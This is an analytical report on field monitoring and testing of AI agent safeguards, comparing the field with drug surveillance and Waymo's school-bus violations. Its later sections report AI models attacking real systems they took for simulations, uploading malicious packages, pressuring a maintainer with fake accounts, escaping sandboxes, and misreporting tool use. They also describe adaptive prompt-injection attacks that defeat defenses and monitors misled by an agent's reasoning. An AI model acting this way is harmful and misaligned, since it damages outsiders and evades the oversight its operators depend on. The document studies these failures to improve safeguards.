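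The later switch for Enterprise and API users provides a second test, with the Pro, Max and Team plans now serving as the comparison. If harm fell in each group just after its own switch, a new model or a change in monitoring could explain both falls only if such changes coincided with both dates. Accounts within a group did not all switch at once, because each default arrived with a software version and people update at different times. Researchers should still group accounts by plan and release date rather than by installed version, because people who update promptly may also be more careful with their files.

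## What should field monitoring of agent safeguards record?

Field monitoring should record the harm that gets past a safeguard, the amount of risky work agents did, and which version of the safeguard was running. It also needs a way to find harm that nobody reported. Voluntary reports miss most drug side effects, and American crash reports for automated cars omit mileage and traffic violations that involve no contact. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, much of the evidence came from cameras on the buses.

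### How medicine watches approved drugs

Doctors and patients send regulators voluntary reports of suspected side effects. These can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for, but most side effects are never reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that estimated the share of side effects that went unreported. The median estimate was 94%.

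Analysts therefore compare a side effect's share of reports between drugs instead of relying on the totals. If muscle damage makes up 5% of the reports about one drug and 0.5% of those about all others, the tenfold difference is worth investigating. This comparison works even if nobody knows how many people took each drug, but news coverage of a side effect can inflate the difference.

Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin, in August 2001 after reports of fatal rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys. In *Cerivastatin and Reports of Fatal Rhabdomyolysis* (2002), Staffa, Chang and Green divided the number of American reports of such deaths by the number of prescriptions for each statin. The rate was 3.16 per million prescriptions for cerivastatin and at most 0.19 for any other statin. For uneven reporting alone to explain this gap, doctors would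 have had to report every death from rhabdomyolysis among patients on cerivastatin and only about 6% of deaths from it among patients on other statins.

In active surveillance, researchers search the health records of everyone who took a drug, whether or not anyone filed a report. Graham, Staffa and colleagues (2004) did this for about 250,000 patients on cholesterol drugs. Patients taking cerivastatin alone went to hospital with rhabdomyolysis about 12 times as often as patients on three other statins. The study confirmed the danger after the drug was withdrawn. The US Food and Drug Administration has since built a system, Sentinel, to run such searches routinely.

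### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated cars and Level 2 driver assistance since 2021. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the rules, effective June 16, 2025. Companies now have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a person outside a car, such as a cyclist. For automated cars, they must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing. They must report less serious automated-car crashes the following month, but many with damage under $1,000 no longer need to be reported. NHTSA also dropped a one-day deadline and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies that had no crashes.

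In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses or mileage to its crash-reporting order. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and says it can request mileage during an investigation. That is reasonable for finding faults, but nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was within its operational design domain. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation. In June 2026, it withdrew AV STEP, a separate proposal for a safety and transparency program, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

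European rules give monitoring a larger role. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is still in force and governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists occurrences for manufacturers to report from vehicles in service. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The UN regulation requires manufacturers to make a safety case before approval and to keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road.

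### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After the update, some cars stopped for a school bus but then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on, as Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

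Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, from September 22, but outsiders found many others. That autumn, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, caught Waymo's cars passing illegally 19 times, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The school district had fitted the cameras to all its buses in 2016. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a bus while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought earlier cases were likely. The crash reporting order would not have revealed such cases, because it covers only physical impacts.

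Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. Their fix made the cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of its way. It passed Waymo's validation and reached all affected cars between November 5 and 17. After a letter from Waymo dated November 5, the district counted five more violations and demanded that the cars stop operating during school bus hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cars in those five violations may not yet have received the update. Waymo declined to suspend service and called its fixes sufficient, Axios reported. On December 10, Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, which formally recorded the update they had already received.

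The violations continued. The district had counted 24 by mid-January, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the one on January 12. (The NTSB is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.) The empty Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix had addressed a different cause. Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning. The NTSB later added an illegal pass on March 25 to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

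On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed, and the NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

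Incidents continued after November 17, so the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. If the fix cut the monthly number of illegal passes by 70%, there would still be as many in the 6.7 school months after it as in the two months before it, so most incidents could easily come afterward. Waymo's count of citations is also incomplete, because a citation normally requires a camera or a police officer, and schools were closed for much of the summer. A useful measure would be illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses, before and after the fix.

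### What to record for an agent

For agent safeguards, the equivalent of an encounter with a stopped bus is a risky action, such as a deletion outside the project folder. A monitoring record could contain the following:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Harm | Lost files, leaked secrets and hours of repair |
| Near misses and reversals | Dangerous actions that the user interrupted or undid |
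| Exposure | Numbers of sessions, actions and risky actions |
| Safeguard state | Mode, version, standing rules and agent model at the time of each action |
| Severity | Size of the harm and whether anyone could reverse it |
| After a block | Whether the agent stopped, took a safer route or did the same thing another way |
| Unflagged sessions | Results of a search for harm in a random sample |

Whether a new version of a check looks better or worse can depend on whether harm is measured per session or per risky action. Suppose the old version let through 10 harmful actions in 100,000 sessions with 5,000 risky actions, and the new version let through 12 in 100,000 sessions with 10,000 risky actions. Harm per session is 20% higher with the new version, but harm per risky action is 40% lower. The check may have improved while agents took on more dangerous work. The company needs both rates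 because users still suffer more harm.

The number of actions a check blocks shows how often it intervened, but not how much harm it prevented. If a check stops 80% of harmful actions and agents attempt 100, it blocks 80 and lets 20 through. If a worse agent model attempts 300, the same check blocks 240 and lets 60 through. The number of blocked actions triples even though the check still stops 80% of harmful actions and three times as many get through. False alarms and repeated attempts at the same action also raise the count.

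The sample of unflagged sessions serves the same purpose as active surveillance in medicine. Suppose a company has a million sessions, and its automated monitoring flags 2,000, of which 40 are harmful. Reviewers then read 10,000 of the other 998,000 sessions and find 2 harmful ones. That suggests the monitoring missed about 200 harmful sessions and found 40 of about 240, or 17%. The estimate is rough because it rests on two cases, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 720. Reviewers could narrow the range by sampling sessions with risky actions at a higher rate and weighting the results to represent all unflagged sessions.

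### A simple alarm rule

A company that reacts to every bad week will waste time on chance variation, while one that waits for a yearly report will react too late. A running total avoids both problems. Suppose a company normally detects two harmful sessions a week and wants to know quickly if the rate doubles. Each week it updates the total as follows:

*new total = old total + harmful sessions this week − 3, but never less than 0*

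The 3 lies midway between the normal rate and the doubled one, so the total tends to stay near zero in normal times and to climb if the rate doubles. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 5:

| Week | Harmful sessions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 (alarm) |

None of these weeks alone is alarming, since five or more harmful sessions would occur by chance about once in 19 normal weeks. If the sessions are independent, the rule gives a false alarm about once in 190 weeks and detects a doubling after about five weeks on average. A company that applied the rule separately to 20 kinds of harm would get a false alarm about every ten weeks.

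The 3 and the 5 have to change as usage grows, or more sessions alone will set off the alarm. Better detection can also set it off, because the rule counts only the harm the company finds. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. Very severe harm, such as the loss of a live database, should trigger an investigation the first time it happens.

### Release in stages and limits on use

Releasing a new version to a few users first limits the damage if it is bad, but a small group reveals only large problems. If 10% of the users in the example got the new version, the company would expect 0.4 harmful sessions in two weeks. If it stopped the release on finding three or more, it would stop a version ten times as dangerous 76% of the time, but one twice as dangerous only 5% of the time. The company has to use the running total to detect smaller increases after the full release.

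An agent could have conditions of use, modeled on a car's operational design domain, that specify which systems it may touch, whether a tested backup must exist, and how long it may run unattended. Outside those conditions, it could return to manual approval or lose the ability to delete anything. The log should record whether each action was inside the conditions. If harm occurs inside them, the conditions may be too wide or the safeguard too weak. Frequent use outside them suggests that nobody is enforcing them.

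After problems around construction zones, Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and correct the causes. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25, 2026, nine days after a software update started, according to NHTSA's record of the recall. The problems recurred, and California barred the cars from freeways in November. A rule for resuming should therefore require evidence from use as well as a finished update. For instance, it could require a limited return with a set number of encounters without a problem.

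A company should write its withdrawal criteria before release, when it has less reason to explain away bad results. It could return to the previous version if the alarm goes off and the cause is still unknown after a week. If the safeguard misses a severe harm, the company could bar agents from that type of action until someone explains the miss. If the same failure happens again after a fix, the restriction should be wider than the first one. In most cases, the company should restrict the agent instead of switching off the safeguard, because an agent without the safeguard may do more damage.

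### Which AI incidents companies must report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce it from August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also has a reporting duty for high-risk systems, which would cover an ordinary coding agent only if someone used it for a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027.

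California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws mainly cover catastrophic risks. A deleted home directory, as in the Codex case of July 2026, would not meet California's definition and would probably be too small for the EU's. Like an automated car passing a school bus without hitting anything, most overreach by agents falls below the reporting threshold, even when it reveals a fault that could later do much more damage.

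### Privacy and control of the data

Agent logs can contain source code, passwords and private messages, so they are more sensitive than most crash reports. A company can calculate most of the rates from a few fields for each action, such as its type, the safeguard's version and decision, and the severity of any harm, without keeping the text. Grading the random sample is harder, because a reviewer has to read what the user asked for to tell whether an action was overreach. Customers could review their own sessions and return only the grades. But if participation is voluntary, the customers who agree may be more careful than the rest, in which case the sample would understate harm.

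Vendors also decide what outsiders learn. NHTSA's total for the school bus incidents is confidential, so the public knows that most came after the fix but not how many there were. Austin's school district could challenge Waymo's account because it had its own cameras. Businesses that use agents can also keep independent records, since file servers and backup systems can log deletions even if the agent's vendor doesn't. Vendors could publish harm rates by version with their denominators, and let an outside auditor draw the random sample and recount the harm in it.

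## Where do the three precedents stop applying?

Medicine, driving automation and robotics are least useful as guides to deliberate attacks, because attackers can study a safeguard and change their methods until an attack works. The remedies from these fields also need adjusting, because companies replace AI models often and the models can recognize many tests. But agents are in some ways easier to study than patients or cars, because researchers can rerun a recorded session from any point and change one detail to see whether the agent acts differently.

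### A product that changes during the trial

A drug stays the same after its trial, so doctors who prescribe spironolactone today are prescribing the drug that RALES tested. Agents change within months. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied four successive models that OpenAI deployed in ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026. At that pace, a six-month trial would span about three models. Safeguards change quickly too. The outside company that tested Codex's automated review for Anthropic used the version available on July 17, 2026. OpenAI had released a new version by the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later.

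Even a single model's behavior can change over time. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about a tool, and found that the rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation.

Car software also changes after release, but American regulators require a public record when a company corrects a safety defect. Waymo's recall filing over school buses listed the number of vehicles, the cause and the dates of the fix. A company that fixes a safety check after an agent deletes someone's files has no comparable duty under the AI laws in force. Recalls cover only defects, however, so the routine update that made Waymo's cars drive past the buses needed no such filing when it was released.

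These changes affect long trials most. A trial can still compare two policies, such as running the check with all its updates or keeping permission prompts, but it can't show how well the next version will work, so a company needs a forecast. To forecast a new model's misbehavior before release, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an old model, replaced the last response with one from the new model, and counted the misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, this method was more accurate than an assumption of no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the 20 kinds, and the method was more accurate for 8 of those. Recent records are therefore a decent guide to a version that resembles the last one, although these results concern misbehavior in chat, not a safeguard's misses.

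### Attackers who study the safeguard

Unlike a disease treated with a drug, an attacker can study a published safeguard and look for a way around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks, which trick a model into breaking its rules, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. None withstood strong attacks adapted to it. In one set of scenarios, a fixed list of attacks succeeded in none, while human attackers succeeded in all of them.

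*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap for agents. Its adaptive attackers could observe whether each attempt worked and revise the hidden instructions. Some defenses that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones.

A check's catch rate can fall even if the check doesn't change. Suppose a check stops 95 of 100 known attacks. Attackers discover which five get through, and soon half of all attacks are copies of those five, while the other half are as varied as before. The check now stops 95% of the varied half and none of the copies, which is 47.5% of all attacks.

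An average over past attacks, from a test or from field records, therefore can't predict how often future attacks will succeed. Importance sampling has the same problem because its weights depend on how often each danger occurs, which the attacker decides here. Monitoring still works, but a company should investigate the first case of a new attack method instead of waiting for a rate to rise.

Testers can hire people to attack the current version and report how much effort a successful attack took. They can also keep some attacks secret from the developer, as Apollo Research did with Claude Code's check. However, that didn't show what an attacker could achieve after studying the improved version.

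For accidental harm, past averages can remain valid as long as the agents and their tasks stay similar. The Codex command that deleted home directories, for example, was a mistake, not an attack designed to exploit a weakness in the automated review. Developers should therefore report catch rates for accidents and attacks separately.

### Models that recognize a test

People also behave differently when they know researchers are watching, but researchers can often hide what they are measuring. Hiding this from AI models is harder. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether recorded sessions came from tests or real use. For every type of traditional test, it labeled at least 98.9% of sessions as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". *Evaluation Awareness in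 Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models also differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

Whether a model recognizes a test matters if it changes what the model does. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning explicitly about being tested can make models take fewer covert actions in tests, and that removing this reasoning can make them take more.

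When models suspect they are being tested, it is hard to tell whether newer ones have improved. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in simulated hacking exercises. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, so the researchers could not be confident that better alignment explained the improvement.

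Tests can also overstate how badly an agent would behave in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. The model might behave better when it regards the victims as real.

Developers now report how often models recognize tests but seldom how much difference this makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

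An agent's ability to recognize a test most affects sandbox tests that count its harmful attempts. Randomizing the sandbox doesn't help if every version contains the same clue that it is a test. A check's catch rate is less affected because the tester can insert the harmful actions rather than rely on the agent to attempt them. However, the check is also a model and may recognize tests too, which these studies don't establish because they examined models working as agents.

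Models find it much harder to recognize tests built from real sessions. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, three measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real traffic. A developer can also compare how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in ordinary use, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. This comparison misses cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't say so. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) also points out that some tasks are suspicious in themselves, because people don't normally give a model such high-stakes work.

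### Tests that reached real systems

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The outside company that built the tests had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In July, Anthropic explained three of the incidents mainly as operational failures in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. After a closer look, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly.

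Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a credential from one of them to enter a real security company's database. When Anthropic reran the session with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model tested whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was using a copy of the entire internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target.

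UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had a similar incident in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Järviniemi and colleagues later simulated the same situation and added to the model's working notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed with all 16 pieces included. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

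None of the three precedents prepares a tester for an agent that mistakes a real environment for a simulated one. A robot that fails on hardware has met friction or delays that its simulator modeled incorrectly, but it hasn't made that mistake. A safeguard can't accept an agent's assurance that nobody will be hurt, and a careless test can do the damage it was supposed to measure.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet, and isolation is clearly the right remedy for the tests. Anthropic also believes such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the agent to attack anything, but this is less certain. In simulated coding and data tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox without permission in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

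### One failure in many sessions

Patients have different bodies and doctors, so one patient's bad reaction doesn't mean that the next will have one. But the same agent model and the same check can run in millions of sessions, so the same failure can recur across them. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs of the test all attacked the same real company. Driving automation is closer to agents than medicine is, since one software update caused Waymo cars in different cities to pass school buses.

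Safeguards can also fail together. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reviews sessions afterward would have caught the PyPI attack. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both, but if both miss the same actions, 10% do.

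This weakens the rule of three and the usual calculations of trial size, which assume independent cases. A trial with 470,000 sessions per group can measure a check very well, but only one version of it. Testers should vary the scenarios and include several versions. Developers can also give each safeguard different information. Claude Code's automated check doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, and it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in that incident. This is a partial solution, since the check would have denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like a normal exercise.

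### No physics for software and people

Robotics researchers know that gravity and friction matter, and they can measure both before choosing the ranges of values to simulate. For AI agents, no equation gives the number of ways a person might phrase a request or predicts what an agent will try when a tool is missing.

Ji and colleagues found an example in their test of Claude Code, whose check was designed on the assumption that dangerous actions go through the command line. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable for cleanup tasks, agents edited the underlying files instead, and the check missed 92.9% of unsafe actions in those tasks. Similarly, Anthropic's tests before the incidents had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. Domain randomization would not have found either problem unless someone had thought to vary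 those conditions.

Records of real use can supply many of the missing conditions. Williams and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI employees' coding sessions by having a language model imitate the agent's tools. They gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When another model had to identify the real session in a pair of one real and one simulated, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 11.6% when the simulating model lacked these aids. This is good evidence that the sessions looked real, but it doesn't establish that agents would do the same amount of harm in them as in real use.

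Predictions from an inaccurate copy of the real environment can be very misleading. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Rebuilding everything outside the conversation may be impossible, and connecting an untested agent to live systems would risk causing the harm they want to predict. Comparing simulated and real results after release is still useful because it shows the size of the error, whatever the cause.

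### Harm without an agreed unit

Road safety researchers can count deaths per mile, and both terms are clearly defined. The UK AISI incident has no such obvious measure. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, for Mythos 5 alone. UK AISI also counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. None of these numbers measures how much harm the victims suffered. Runs also vary in length, from about 10 to 34 hours in Anthropic's own four incidents, so a run is a poor substitute for a mile.

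Harm is hardest to compare between companies, because each can choose its own severity scale and unit of use. Hours of repair, for example, are a reasonable measure for deleted files but not for a leaked password. Within a single trial, researchers need only define harm in advance and apply the definition equally to both groups. Catch rates are easier to compare, since they require only deciding whether each action was harmful.

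### What is easier with agents

An agent's log lets researchers look for harm that nobody reported. After discovering the last of its four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents, so complete logs help only if someone searches them well. The reviewer, like the agent, was a Claude model, so the same bad reasoning might persuade both.

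Exact replay can show whether a good outcome was luck. The internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, which would count as a success in a field record. When Anthropic reran the session from that moment, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts. Replay has limits, especially when researchers put a new model into an old one's session. Claude Opus 5 never went ahead from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its attack, but it almost always did from a similar point in the internal model's session. A developer who replayed only the Mythos 5 session would have been far too optimistic about Claude Opus 5.

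Randomization is cheap as well, since a program can assign a safeguard to a team or an account. A company can also run a new check silently beside the current one, recording what the new check would have decided while the current one still protects the user. Reviewers then need to read only the cases where the two disagree:

*extra harmful actions stopped = those only the new check stops − those only the old check stops*

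A silent check can't show what the agent would do after being blocked. In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions after a block, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target.

Companies can also withdraw AI agent safeguards faster than drugs or driving software. They can change a check that runs on their own servers without waiting for users to install anything. By contrast, tablets remain in people's cupboards after a drug recall, and Waymo needed 12 days to get its first school bus fix to every affected car.

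The table applies each remedy to each difference. "No" under "Attackers" means that past results can't predict the success of future attacks.

| Remedy | Updates | Attackers | Test recognition | Shared failures | No physics | No unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized sandbox tests | Transfers | No | With changes | With changes | With changes | Transfers |
| Checking simulations against real results | With changes | No | Transfers | With changes | Transfers | Transfers |
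| Rule of three | With changes | No | With changes | With changes | Transfers | Transfers |
| Pragmatic trials and comparisons of records | With changes | No | Transfers | With changes | Transfers | With changes |
| Field monitoring | Transfers | With changes | Transfers | With changes | Transfers | With changes |
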